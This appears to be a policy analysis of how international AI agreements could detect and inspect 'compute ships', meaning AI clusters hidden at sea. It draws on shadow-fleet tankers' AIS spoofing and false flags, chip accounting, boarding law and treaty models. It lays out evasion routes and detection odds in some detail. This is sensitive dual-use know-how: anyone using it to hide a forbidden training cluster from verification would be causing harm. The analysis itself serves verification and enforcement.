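Monthly counts include fewer tankers than sanctions lists, partly because voyages are long. A tanker that needs two months for a round trip from the Baltic to Asia loads only every other month. Other listed ships are idle or have moved to other trades. The difference between 673 and 184 therefore doesn't mean 489 tankers have disappeared.

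### Known ships that keep sailing

Sanctioned shadow tankers carried 60% of Russia's seaborne oil in October 2026, according to *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026). Tankers owned or insured by companies in the G7 and allied countries carried another 37%, and unsanctioned shadow tankers carried the remaining 3%. So about 95% of the shadow fleet's oil travelled on ships that at least one government had already identified and sanctioned.

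Sanctioning a ship often fails to stop it. By December 2025, Western governments had sanctioned 621 Russian oil tankers, but the KSE Institute noted that the number still loading in Russia was rising every month. SourceMaterial's *Shadow fleet slicks test limits of EU sanctions* (2025) found that Russian-linked vessels kept dumping oil near Europe's shores after governments had sanctioned them.

Investigators know less about where the oil goes. According to the KSE Institute, the destination was unknown for 47% of the fleet's shipments in October 2026, and for 61% of the volume from Baltic ports. Some of these tankers were probably still at sea when analysts compiled the data. Even so, an analyst may know a tanker's name, age and sanctions record without knowing who will buy its cargo.

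### Why many owners gave up false flags

A ship sails under a false flag when it claims to belong to a country that hasn't registered it. This can hide its legal status for a while, but it gives foreign navies a reason to board and check its papers. At the end of October 2025, 112 shadow vessels were using false flags. A year later only 40 were, and they carried 3% of the fleet's Russian oil, as Wickenden reports.

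Many owners chose the Russian flag instead. Over the same year, the number of Russian-flagged shadow tankers delivering oil rose from 20 to 62, and their share of the Russian oil carried by the fleet rose from 6% to 47%. Most of the tankers that joined Russia's registry were already under sanctions, according to The Insider's *More than 100 "shadow fleet" oil tankers have switched* (2026).

*Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, offers an explanation for why tankers are moving to the Russian flag. Russia had benefited from keeping its distance from these tankers, but cooperative registries closed and detentions made false flags riskier. Some of the tankers now pass through the English Channel with military escorts. Their owners have in effect given up some concealment in return for a state's protection.

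Changing flag doesn't prevent identification, because the IMO number stays with the hull. The KSE Institute followed 41 tankers that had carried Russian oil under Equatorial Guinea's flag since December 2025. It traced 20 of them back to the registers of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and found that 12 had already changed flag again, mostly to Russia's. Forty of the 41 had been sanctioned by at least one government.

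### The New Konk's borrowed identity

To hide a ship's identity, a crew also has to conceal its IMO number, as the crew of the *New Konk*, a tanker that supplies North Korea, has done. *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) reconstructs the tanker's history from photographs, satellite images, AIS data and the work of the UN Panel of Experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

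| Date | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The ship traded legally as the *Woo Bong* | Photograph |
| 19 June 2019 | It transferred oil to the *Vifine* at sea | Photograph |
| October 2019 | It stopped broadcasting its own IMO number and radio number | AIS |
| August 2020 | It broadcast the identity of another ship, the *Mouson 328* | Satellite image of a ship with the *New Konk*'s shape and dimensions |
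| Late 2020 | A shipyard in eastern China repainted its red deck green, and it became the *F.Lonline* | Satellite images from before and after |
| April 2023 | It fell silent, then reappeared on AIS ten days later in another place | Satellite image of the ship at its original location |

The borrowed identity was fairly convincing because it belonged to a real ship, the *Mouson 328*, which was also part of North Korea's fleet. The *Mouson 328* had taken a new radio number, which freed the old one for the *New Konk*. Both ships could therefore broadcast at the same time, and the usual check for one number appearing in two places would have found nothing.

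The *New Konk*'s hull exposed it instead. A shipyard can repaint a deck in days, but changing a ship's length or moving its superstructure is a major job. Company records also helped by showing that the *New Konk* and the *Vifine* belonged to two firms that shared a Hong Kong address, and that their owners had registered both ships in the same month.

The satellite image that exposed the false identity was taken about ten months after the ship stopped using its own identification numbers. The Panel may have suspected it sooner, but ten months would be long enough for a large cluster to finish a forbidden training run. The Panel also already knew what the *New Konk* looked like. Analysts would have no particular reason to check a ship's hull against old photographs if the ship had never attracted attention.

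### Ten days of silence in April 2023

The *New Konk*'s AIS went silent in the East China Sea. A satellite image from 8 April shows the ship in Sansha Bay, on China's east coast. Ten days after the silence began, its AIS returned and placed it off southern China, but Hastings and colleagues found from satellite imagery that the ship hadn't left its original location.

AIS data alone would not have revealed this, because even at 10 knots a ship can cover 2,400 nautical miles in ten days, far more than the distance between the two places. Exposing the deception required an image of the ship's real location, preferably taken after the false signal began. An image from the first day of silence would only have shown where the ship started.

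The ship was preparing to deliver more sanctioned oil despite almost four years of attention since the 2019 photograph. Hastings and colleagues published their account in September 2026, more than three years after the deception, although analysts may have noticed the deception earlier. The Panel of Experts had stopped work by then because Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in 2024.

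This is the tanker case most similar to a compute ship at anchor, because a silent ship stayed still while its AIS record suggested that it had moved. It shows that researchers can find such a ship with ordinary satellite images, but they were looking for one particular ship and knew its size, shape and usual waters.

### The Pirop's two positions

A cruder attempt involved the Russian-flagged tanker *Pirop* on 27 August 2026. Some of its AIS messages placed it near the Bosphorus, while others sent at the same time placed it about 800 kilometres away, farther along the Turkish coast. The Financial Times reported the case in October, according to a summary in FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026).

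Anyone with both sets of messages could have known that same day that at least one position was false. A satellite image of either place could have shown which one, and the Turkish traffic controllers who track ships through the strait could have identified it too.

FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) reports that analysts think shadow tankers now falsify their positions to avoid Ukrainian drones as well as sanctions. A false position may not need to fool anyone for long to serve that purpose. In December 2025, at least two tankers seemed to be following the Georgian and Turkish coasts instead of crossing the open Black Sea, which made the trip about 70% longer. Insurance Journal's *Russian Oil Tankers Cleave to Turkish Coast to Cut Drone Risks* (2025) warned that these tracks might also be false.

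Drone operators need a target's position within hours, so a deception that lasts a day may be enough to protect a tanker. A compute ship would need to stay hidden for months. The *Pirop* also kept broadcasting its own identity, so the false messages hid only its position. The exposure seems to have had little effect on the ship, and nobody appears to have boarded it afterward.

Some tankers repeat a simpler deception for much longer. The Insider noticed in data from Starboard that the *Caruzo* has switched off its AIS before entering the Black Sea since July 2025, so its last known position made it look as if it had stayed in the Bosphorus for months. A large tanker is unlikely to stay that long in such a busy strait. Switching off AIS hid the ship's movements for part of each voyage, but Ukrainian military intelligence had linked it to Russian oil shipments going back to October 2023.

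### The boarding of the Boracay

French forces boarded the tanker *Boracay* off Saint-Nazaire in the autumn of 2025. The ship had also sailed as the *Pushpa* and the *Kiwala*, and French authorities wanted to know which country it belonged to and what it was doing there (Eyal, 2025, *The growing threat from Russia's shadow fleet*). President Macron said the crew had committed very serious offences.

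Estonia and France both found the tanker in 2025, but neither held it for long. Estonia detained it in April, when it was still called the *Kiwala*, because it had no valid flag. France recognised it less than six months later despite its new name, but French commandos only "visited briefly", according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia's Shadowy Oil Export Network Shows Signs of Central Coordination* (2026). The tanker was soon back at sea.

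The boarding didn't publicly settle what else the ship might have been doing. Governments knew the ship's identity and soldiers had been on its bridge, yet in July 2026 The Maritime Executive's *Covert Maritime Intelligence and Russia's Shadow Fleet* still described it as widely suspected of supporting Russian intelligence operations.

Boardings have since become more common. In August, an EU naval force boarded the *Sun* in the Mediterranean to verify its flag (Schuler, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026). In October, the French navy boarded another tanker in the Indian Ocean (The Moscow Times, *French Navy Boards Russia-Linked Tanker in Indian Ocean*, 2026).

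Kaca and Pastucha's *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure* counts more than a dozen tankers detained in EU waters in 2025 and 2026, and several that the US Coast Guard seized in early 2026. A dozen is about 2% of the number of ships on the EU's list, so most shadow tankers have kept sailing because governments have not stopped them.

Detention may be getting more expensive for tanker owners. EU member states can now confiscate and sell detained shadow tankers' cargo, according to a law firm's note in FleetLeaks' *EU Toughens Russia Sanctions with Latest Packages* (2026). Losing a full cargo would cost an owner far more than a delay of a few days.

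### What a compute ship could avoid

Tankers have to do business, and they can be observed at each stage of it. The table compares these stages with what a compute ship needs.

| What exposes a tanker | Would it expose a compute ship? |
|---|---|
| It loads at oil terminals that satellites watch | Only when it takes on the chips and fuel, which it may do once |
| It transfers cargo to other ships | Only if its tanks are too small and it has to refuel at sea |
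| It delivers to a buyer, who keeps records | No, because a trained model can go ashore on a drive or by satellite link |
| It needs insurance, a flag and access to ports | Much less if a government runs it |
| Investigators know its hull from earlier voyages | Yes, if it is a converted merchant ship that they have reason to check |
| Its owner's other ships and companies lead back to it | Possibly, through the firms that bought the chips or paid for the conversion |

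Repeated visits make a ship much more likely to be identified. Suppose a tanker calls at a watched terminal once a month, and each call has a 30% chance of revealing its identity. Over six months, the chance that at least one call reveals it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. A compute ship that loads everything in a single call has a 30% chance of being identified this way. The 30% is invented, but the gap would be large for most plausible values.

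Tanker owners also have little reason to pay for a deception that would survive close inspection, because they can often keep trading after exposure. A government that had broken an AI agreement might lose the whole advantage of its secret cluster if inspectors identified the ship. It would probably plan more carefully and could use a navy's resources, so the mistakes of tanker crews are a poor guide to how many it would make.

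However, much of the public evidence on tankers comes from journalists, small research groups and UN experts with limited budgets. Parties to an AI agreement could direct intelligence satellites at a suspected ship and question the shipyard that converted it. Governments also can't easily board every one of the hundreds of shadow tankers, but they could concentrate on a few suspected compute ships.

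### The ships that nobody caught

All these cases come from ships that somebody exposed, so they show which methods can expose a ship but not how often those methods work. If 100 ships tried to hide their identities and investigators exposed 60 of them, after ten months on average, every published case would describe a ship that failed to hide, and the ten-month average would leave out the 40 that stayed hidden.

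Analysts can use trade figures to put an upper limit on the number of undetected oil tankers. If importers recorded much more Russian oil than known tankers had carried, analysts would look for the ships they had missed. False papers about a cargo's origin make this comparison less exact. The nearest equivalent for ships carrying AI clusters is to count AI chips, but enough chips are unaccounted for to fill several ships.

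Gaps in tracking data can also make known ships seem hidden. A website may list most sanctioned tankers as "unobserved" because its receivers don't cover the places where the tankers sail. In November 2021, the number of AIS signals available from Chinese waters dropped after China blocked public access to shipping data, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2021). The ships had not all switched off their transponders. About 30% of the shadow fleet's Russian oil goes to China, so a service without good Chinese data would lose track of many tankers as they arrived.

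Tankers that store oil at sea can stay in one place for months, as a compute ship might. In late 2025, S&P Global counted 11 such tankers holding 9.2 million barrels of Russian oil, the most in at least nine years. Analysts could count these tankers because they had tracked the oil from Russian ports. A compute ship that had never carried oil would not appear in such a count, even if it were anchored next to one of the tankers.

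## From an unidentified ship to proof of what it carries

Investigators rarely doubt that a shadow tanker carries oil, whereas they have to prove what a compute ship carries. Heat, exhaust and months without a port call may suggest that a ship is running an AI cluster, but confirming it takes records, a witness or an inspection. Most of the records date from before the ship sails. An inspection at sea normally needs permission from the flag state, which may be the government hiding the ship.

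### Shipyards, surveyors and engine makers

An ordinary dry-dock visit takes a few weeks, while a conversion could take about a year, so a large ship that stays in a yard for months is worth a closer look. Sharp images might show an opening cut in the deck, engines weighing hundreds of tonnes sitting on the quay, or cranes lowering equipment into the hull.

Watching for this is fairly cheap. The Federation of American Scientists says commercial optical images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. If a yard covers 4 square kilometres, weekly images for a year cost about $3,000 at the lowest price. For 200 yards, that comes to about $600,000, or $12 million at $300 per square kilometre.

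The images can't show chips, though, and a ship with its engines below deck and seawater cooling would lack the rows of generators and cooling fans that reveal a data centre on land. From above, converting a tanker to carry an AI cluster would also look much like converting it into a powership or an oil production vessel, and some naval yards work under a roof. So an image mainly gives investigators a reason to question the yard.

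A classification society would normally have to approve the conversion of a merchant ship. Its surveyors review the drawings, go aboard and record the new engines, so both they and their records could provide evidence of the conversion. They are less likely to catch the cluster in operation. Societies survey ships every year, but each survey can take place up to three months before or after its due date, so two annual surveys can be 18 months apart, which leaves ample time for a six-month training run.

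Insurers would also ask about the cargo, because 33,000 chips at $30,000 each are worth about $1 billion, far more than an old tanker. But a government can bear the risk of loss itself, and its navy can approve the conversion without a civilian surveyor.

Orders for engines are harder to avoid, because only a few companies make marine generator engines large enough for a compute ship. Each engine has a serial number and normally an emissions certificate, and the maker usually sends staff to start it up. An old tanker has no ordinary use for several engines of this size. A buyer could get around this by taking over a powership or ordering from a manufacturer in its own country.

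Orders for cooling equipment are less informative, because every ship has seawater pumps and heat exchangers. The exception is units that distribute coolant among server racks, which a shipyard has little reason to buy unless it is building a data centre.

### What the count of AI chips can tell investigators

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is the main public record of who owns the world's AI chips. In figures Koopmanschap and Barten cited in mid-2026, Epoch AI had traced about 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to everyone else.

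The 20 million "chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten cite are almost certainly H100-equivalents. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

The "other" owners include smaller cloud companies, state-backed projects, ordinary businesses and national laboratories, according to Epoch AI, so the remainder is not a hidden stockpile. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, runs 850 megawatts of data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough estimate of about a million chips with no traceable owner is a better guide to how much someone could hide. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a bookkeeping error that had inflated the "other" category by around a million H100-equivalents, as much computing as ten ships carrying 100,000 each.

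Tracing chips to an owner also doesn't rule out that they are on a ship. Epoch AI records who owns chips, not where they are or what they are used for. A government could take 100,000 H100-equivalents from a company publicly known to own them without changing the count. That would be about 9% of China's 1.12 million.

The count is also out of date, because it stops at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If the untraced share has stayed the same, the 4.5 million would grow to nearly 12 million by the end of 2026.

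Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved AI chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and journalists have detected only a quarter of the smuggling.

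One of the cases involves about as many chips as a compute ship would carry. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted them, but the case suggests that comparing deliveries with an on-site count can reveal a shortage of this size, even if it can't show where the chips went.

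Customs records allow a similar comparison. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But if a government loads a ship in its own port with chips it already has, those chips may never appear in another country's customs data.

### Applying the verification proposals to a ship

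Koopmanschap and Barten list the measures in the eight proposals they compared. Some of these measures would work worse for a ship than for a building, but aircraft would work better.

| Measure | Proposals that include it | Use against a compute ship |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip locations | 7 | Shows which declared site the chips came from |
| On-site inspectors | 7 | Can notice chips leaving a declared site; can board the ship only with consent |
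| Inspections on demand | 6 | Useful if the agreement covers ships |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 | Useful, especially for yard workers and former crew |
| Monitoring of electricity use | 5 | None if the ship makes its own power |
| Aircraft | 5 | Can fly past without permission on the high seas |

Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors can keep track of chips by counting them at declared sites and installing cameras to check that none leave. These methods need no new technology, and they could expose a compute ship while its chips were still on land.

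Alternatively, the chips could prove their own location. Servers in several countries would send each chip a signal and time its reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that takes 30 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 4,500 kilometres of the server. That is far too coarse to locate a ship, but it might show that the chip is not in the building its owner declared.

A chip on a silent ship would not reply, which should raise an alarm wherever the ship was. This would work only for chips with the right security features. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so the owner of a compute ship might leave a device on land to answer for the chips.

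Whistleblowers need no special hardware. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively ready to use, but can't say how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Suppose 60 people on the ship and 440 on land know, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or 92%. If only the 60 on board know, it falls to 26%. If all 500 know but each has only a 0.05% chance of reporting it, it is 22%.

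A government would therefore try to tell yard workers as little as possible and choose a loyal crew. Interviewers could still ask engineers what they installed, even if the engineers didn't know why. They could also ask why several AI specialists had been away from their usual jobs for six months.

### Investigating a suspect ship from outside

A government can keep foreign aircraft out of the airspace over its land, but they are free to fly over a ship more than 12 nautical miles from any coast. A patrol aircraft can photograph a suspect ship's IMO number and measure the heat from its funnels. A nearby ship can measure the temperature of the water around the suspect ship and listen to its generators. Once investigators know which ship it is, they can question shipyards, fuel suppliers and the flag state about it.

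Fuel records are particularly useful because they indicate how much power a ship generated. If a ship loaded 31,400 tonnes of LNG and used it all in six months without going anywhere, it probably generated about 50 megawatts throughout. With that much power, 33,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in six months, which exceeds two of the four strict limits in the draft agreements. The chips projected for 2028 would exceed all four with the same power.

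High energy use doesn't prove that a ship is training AI, because a ship full of machines mining cryptocurrency would burn as much fuel and give off as much heat. Someone has to see the hardware to tell the two apart.

Investigators might consider hacking into the ship's computers instead, but that may also be illegal. *Law of the sea*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), concludes that a state can breach another's freedom of navigation by cyber means, without touching the ship. Intelligence agencies might hack the ship anyway, but the other parties could find the evidence hard to check.

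### Who may board a ship

The Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) sets out the rules (United Nations, 1982). The United States has not joined it but accepts most of its navigation rules as binding custom.

Under Article 92 of UNCLOS, a ship on the high seas is subject only to its flag state's jurisdiction, apart from exceptions in UNCLOS or other treaties. Articles 95 and 96 give warships and government ships used only for non-commercial service complete immunity from the jurisdiction of every other state.

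Article 110 contains the main exceptions for other ships. A warship may board a foreign ship if there are reasonable grounds to suspect one of the following:

- The ship is engaged in piracy.
- It is engaged in the slave trade.
- It is making unauthorised broadcasts, and the warship's state has jurisdiction over them.
- It has no nationality.
- It has the same nationality as the warship but is flying another flag or refusing to show one.

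Article 110 does not list a missing AIS signal or an AI cluster as grounds for boarding. Its broadcasting rule covers radio and television for the general public, so it would not apply to a ship that serves AI users by satellite. However, the article allows boarding under other treaties, so an AI agreement could add its own grounds.

A state's powers increase as the ship approaches its coast.

| Where the ship is | Merchant ship | Warship or non-commercial government ship |
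|---|---|---|
| High seas | Other states need the flag state's consent, an Article 110 ground or a treaty | Other states need the flag state's consent |
| Exclusive economic zone, up to 200 nautical miles out | Much the same, but the coastal state controls resources and fixed installations | Other states need the flag state's consent |
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles out | The coastal state can stop passage that is not innocent | The coastal state can order a warship to leave |
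| Port | The port state can inspect it under its own laws | The port state can refuse entry but needs consent to board |

Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through the territorial sea. Their passage must be continuous and quick, and they may stop only as part of ordinary navigation or in an emergency. A compute ship anchored there for months is not passing through, so the coastal state could act against it.

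A ship that trains a model while sailing past is a harder case. Under UNCLOS, passage is not innocent if the ship does anything without "a direct bearing on passage", and training a model seems to fit that description. But Article 21 stops coastal states from setting rules for the equipment of passing ships unless those rules apply generally accepted international standards. A ban on AI clusters aboard would therefore be easier to defend if many countries had agreed to it. States bordering straits used for international navigation have even less power, because they may not hamper or suspend transit.

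The exclusive economic zone matters mainly for barges. The coastal state has jurisdiction over installations and structures there, and sovereign rights over energy from water, currents and wind. A barge moored for years might count as an installation, and the coastal state could object to a wave-powered cluster whatever flag it flies.

A coastal state can also chase a ship from its own waters onto the high seas and arrest it there. Under UNCLOS, the pursuers must first order the ship to stop, with a signal its crew can see or hear, and then follow it without interruption. A satellite image of the ship in territorial waters is therefore not enough to start a pursuit. If the state had no right to stop the ship, it must pay for any loss the stop caused.

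### A merchant ship whose flag state cooperates

If investigators trace a suspicious ship to a private owner and an ordinary shipping register, they can show the flag state their evidence and ask it to confirm the registration. UNCLOS requires a flag state to investigate when another state reports that it has failed to control one of its ships properly. The flag state can order the ship into port, send its own inspectors or let another country's navy board.

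The flag state also decides what the visitors may do. Permission to check papers doesn't necessarily include permission to open the hold, copy data or seize equipment, so investigators should ask explicitly for permission to do each of these, and to detain the ship if they find a cluster.

The main risk is delay, but the crew could not use it to get rid of the hardware. A 50-megawatt ship's 33,000 chips fill about 825 racks weighing 660 tonnes, and throwing the racks overboard would probably take days. Within minutes, however, the crew could destroy the drives that hold the model, so inspectors are much more likely to find an unregistered cluster than proof of what it trained.

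### A ship with a false flag

A ship with a false flag may have no nationality, in which case Article 110 of UNCLOS allows a warship to board it. European navies have boarded shadow tankers on this basis. UNCLOS treats a ship that switches between two flags for convenience in much the same way.

The boarding party begins with the ship's papers and may examine the ship further if its suspicion remains. The purpose is to settle the ship's nationality rather than to search for chips, but the party will see any server racks in the holds it walks through. If the suspicion was unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is owed compensation.

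What happens after the boarding is less clear. Some governments believe they can apply their own laws to any stateless ship, while others think they need a further connection to it. Running an AI cluster at sea is also not generally a crime, so the boarding state might have nothing to charge the crew with. Parties to an agreement could solve this by making it an offence under their national laws to run an undeclared cluster on a stateless ship.

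The government behind the ship could try to prevent the boarding by claiming the ship as its own, much as Russia has taken shadow tankers into its register, but investigators would then know which government to question.

### A naval auxiliary

Other states have the fewest legal options against a compute ship that a navy operates. They may follow, photograph and measure it, but because it has immunity, they may not board without consent, however strong their evidence. The ship keeps this immunity in port. In 2012, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Ghana to release the *Libertad*, an Argentine navy training ship held in port over a debt claim.

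A vessel has a warship's immunity only if it belongs to the armed forces, carries their external marks, has a commissioned officer in command and has a crew under military discipline. A converted tanker with civilian sailors and a merchant ship's markings doesn't qualify. It could still be immune as a government ship, but only while used solely for non-commercial service. If its owner sold access to the cluster, other states could argue that the ship had lost that immunity.

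A government also can't easily claim immunity for a ship while denying that the ship is its own. If it acknowledges the ship, it can keep inspectors off, but the other parties would then know which government was refusing to explain why a stationary auxiliary was generating 50 megawatts.

### What an agreement would have to add

The simplest addition is consent to boarding in advance. Several existing agreements provide models for merchant ships:

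- **The 2004 agreement between the United States and Liberia** covers ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related materials. If Liberia acknowledges a request to board and doesn't answer within two hours, the United States may go ahead.
- **The 2005 protocol to the convention against unlawful acts at sea** covers similar cargoes. States can agree in advance to boarding if they don't reply within four hours, but they don't have to.
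- **The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement** lets members of a regional fisheries body inspect fishing vessels of any party in that body's waters, without asking for permission each time.
- **UN Security Council Resolution 2375**, adopted in 2017 against North Korea, requires a flag state that refuses an inspection at sea to send the ship to a suitable port for one.

An AI agreement could combine a four-hour deadline with the duty to send a ship to port after a refusal. A short deadline matters less for an AI cluster than for drugs or weapons, which a crew can quickly throw overboard. But a ship at 15 knots covers 60 nautical miles in four hours, so someone would have to keep it in sight.

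The agreement should also prohibit ships from carrying more than a certain number of unregistered AI chips. Inspectors could then prove a violation by counting racks and checking serial numbers, instead of showing that the ship had trained a forbidden model. If the parties wanted to allow declared clusters at sea, they could put cameras and resident inspectors aboard, as some have proposed for clusters on land.

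None of the four boarding models covers warships, so the parties would need a separate arrangement for naval vessels. Arms control treaties offer some precedents. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could check the number of warheads on a missile aboard a submarine at its base, while covers hid the warheads' design. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state cover sensitive equipment and switch off computer displays before inspectors enter.

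A navy could similarly cover its weapons and communications equipment but let inspectors into any compartment large enough for several hundred racks. If it refused an inspection, it could offer to shut down the ship's large generators for a few days while aircraft watched. This is a much weaker check, because it would show only that any cluster aboard was not running at the time.

The parties could inspect ships in their own ports without waiting for flag states to agree. UNCLOS allows a state to enforce the conditions under which foreign ships enter its ports, and one condition could be that any merchant ship with unusually large generators and a long unexplained absence must be inspected. This might catch a compute ship before or after its voyage, but not one that used only its own government's ports.

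Finally, an agreement binds only the states that join it. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, so their consent to boarding would cover a large share of the ships that someone might convert. All three already have boarding agreements with the United States on weapons of mass destruction, and they could agree to add AI chips to the cargoes covered.

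## Three ways a compute ship might try to stay unidentified

A government with a compute ship could keep it silent far from land, sail it openly under a false description, or moor it as a barge in its own waters. Each option would obstruct a search at a different stage. The estimates below assume that the vessel runs for six months without refuelling at sea, and that searchers can observe it from outside but have no right to board.

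How long the ship must stay hidden depends on which training limit its owner wants to break. Of the four draft agreements with strict limits on training, one sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table assumes the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW, H100s | 6,700 | 22 days | 6 years |
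| 10 MW, 2028 chips | 20,000 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 50 MW, H100s | 33,000 | 4 days | 15 months |
| 50 MW, 2028 chips | 100,000 | 35 hours | 5 months |
| 150 MW, H100s | 100,000 | 35 hours | 5 months |
| 150 MW, 2028 chips | 300,000 | 12 hours | 7 weeks |

Even the smallest ship could break two of the four limits within about three weeks. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one of the drafts also prohibits clusters faster than 10¹⁹ operations per second, and another prohibits those faster than 10²⁰. The 10-megawatt ship's cluster has a peak speed of 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so under the stricter draft its owner would break the agreement just by assembling it.

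### A silent ship on the high seas

A converted merchant ship could leave port normally, stop transmitting AIS two days later and stay in mid-ocean. After a few months without a port call, its name would stand out on a list of missing large ships. Searchers may therefore identify the ship long before they find it.

The chance of finding a stationary ship in mid-ocean depends mostly on which waters radar satellites image. Routine civilian monitoring returns to the same coastal waters, so the chance that anyone detects the ship within six months is perhaps 5 to 20%, though this range is a judgement. If satellites swept a new 1% of the ocean every day, the chance would be about 82%, and at 5% a day they would almost certainly find the ship. They would have less time to find a ship with a faster cluster. A 150-megawatt ship with chips from 2028 could reach the highest training limit in seven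 weeks, and the chance of detecting it in that time would be 37% at 1% daily coverage and 91% at 5%.

Governments have other sensors but publish little about how well they work. According to a declassified history quoted in The Space Review, an online magazine, by 1975 American POPPY satellites were locating radar-equipped ships anywhere on Earth, even if their captains switched the radar on only for moments. The magazine also says that in tests earlier that decade, the US Navy received reports from another satellite system about two hours after the observation. A crew that used its radar even briefly today would therefore be taking a serious risk.

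Searchers might still hear a ship that transmits nothing. Teague and colleagues note that the American Cold War hydrophone network could detect a source of less than one watt from several hundred kilometres away in deep water. Reuters found at least 30 contracts, signed over three years, for the US Navy's revived undersea surveillance programme. A compute ship's generators would send a steady hum into the water from one place for months, whereas the noise of passing ships comes and goes. That difference ought to help analysts identify the hum, but nobody has published a test of this.

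Once a satellite has found the ship, someone has to go and look at it to identify it. A patrol vessel 1,500 nautical miles away would need about four days to reach that position at 15 knots. In that time, a ship sailing at 10 knots could move almost 1,000 nautical miles, so satellites would have to keep tracking it until the patrol arrived.

The size of the cluster has little effect on whether radar detects the ship, but it matters more when analysts sort the detections. A 10-megawatt ship might be only 130 metres long. To allow for errors in measured length, analysts would have to examine vessels down to about 85 metres, which would include many more innocent ships. The ship's exhausts and warm water would also be closer to those of an ordinary working ship.

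With routine monitoring, the search would most likely stall at detection. With regular sweeps, it would reach confirmation and stall there if the flag state refused to help. Radar is most likely to expose the ship by finding it in the same place on two sweeps. A fire or a medical emergency aboard could also give it away, but searchers can't plan on one.

### A ship in plain sight with a false purpose

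A ship that broadcasts its real name and position is easy to detect and identify, but searchers still have to notice that its stated purpose is false and then prove it. Judging by past cases, this can take years.

In 1974, the CIA used a ship called the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency had persuaded the billionaire Howard Hughes to present the ship as his own deep-sea mining vessel, according to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project Azorian*. Two Soviet navy ships often visited the site and once asked what the crew was doing. The crew answered, "We are conducting ocean mining tests", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. A Soviet tug ended its last close watch while part of the submarine was still being lifted into the ship.

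The first press reports appeared in February 1975, and fuller accounts followed in March, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American records. The false description had survived close observation by Soviet crews and lasted about six months after the operation ended, until journalists exposed it. A compute ship could likewise finish its work before anyone revealed its purpose.

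Iran's *Saviz* is a closer match because it stayed still. The Maritime Executive's *Iran's Spy Ship Activity Extends Beyond the Red Sea* (2025) reports that the *Saviz* and its successor, the *Behshad*, held a position off Eritrea from late 2016 until January 2024. The *Saviz* was officially a merchant ship, but Covert Shores' *IRGC Saviz Update* describes it as most likely a covert base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Observers had seen uniformed men aboard. Iran said the ship was helping to fight piracy, according to AP's coverage of a 2021 attack on it.

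After seven years, outsiders still had no proof of what the two ships did. The Lowy Institute's *Iran's shadow hand in Houthi Red Sea attacks* called the *Behshad*'s exact role a matter of conjecture, though probably clear to intelligence agencies. No agreement gave anyone the right to inspect the ships, and without that right a search can go years without confirming what a ship does. Suspicion alone can still put a ship in danger, since someone attacked the *Saviz* anyway.

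Searchers have one advantage with a compute ship, because its stated purpose has to account for its use of power.

| Stated purpose | What searchers can check |
|---|---|
| Tanker storing oil | Whether anyone saw it load oil. Storage needs little electricity, though heavy oil may need heating |
| Floating power station | Whether the electricity it delivers ashore matches the fuel it burns |
| Drilling or mining ship | Whether it has permits and regular supply boats, and whether its power use varies with the work and the weather |
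| Cryptocurrency mine | Only the machines themselves |
| Naval auxiliary | Fuel deliveries and heat. Most other records are secret |

Many working ships use about 10 megawatts, so a cluster drawing that much would rarely seem suspicious. Drawing 50 megawatts would be hard to explain on an idle tanker or freighter, and few purposes would plausibly explain 150. A heat image with a resolution of a few metres could reveal that a ship was using too much power for its stated purpose, but someone would first have to decide to photograph it, even though it was not hiding.

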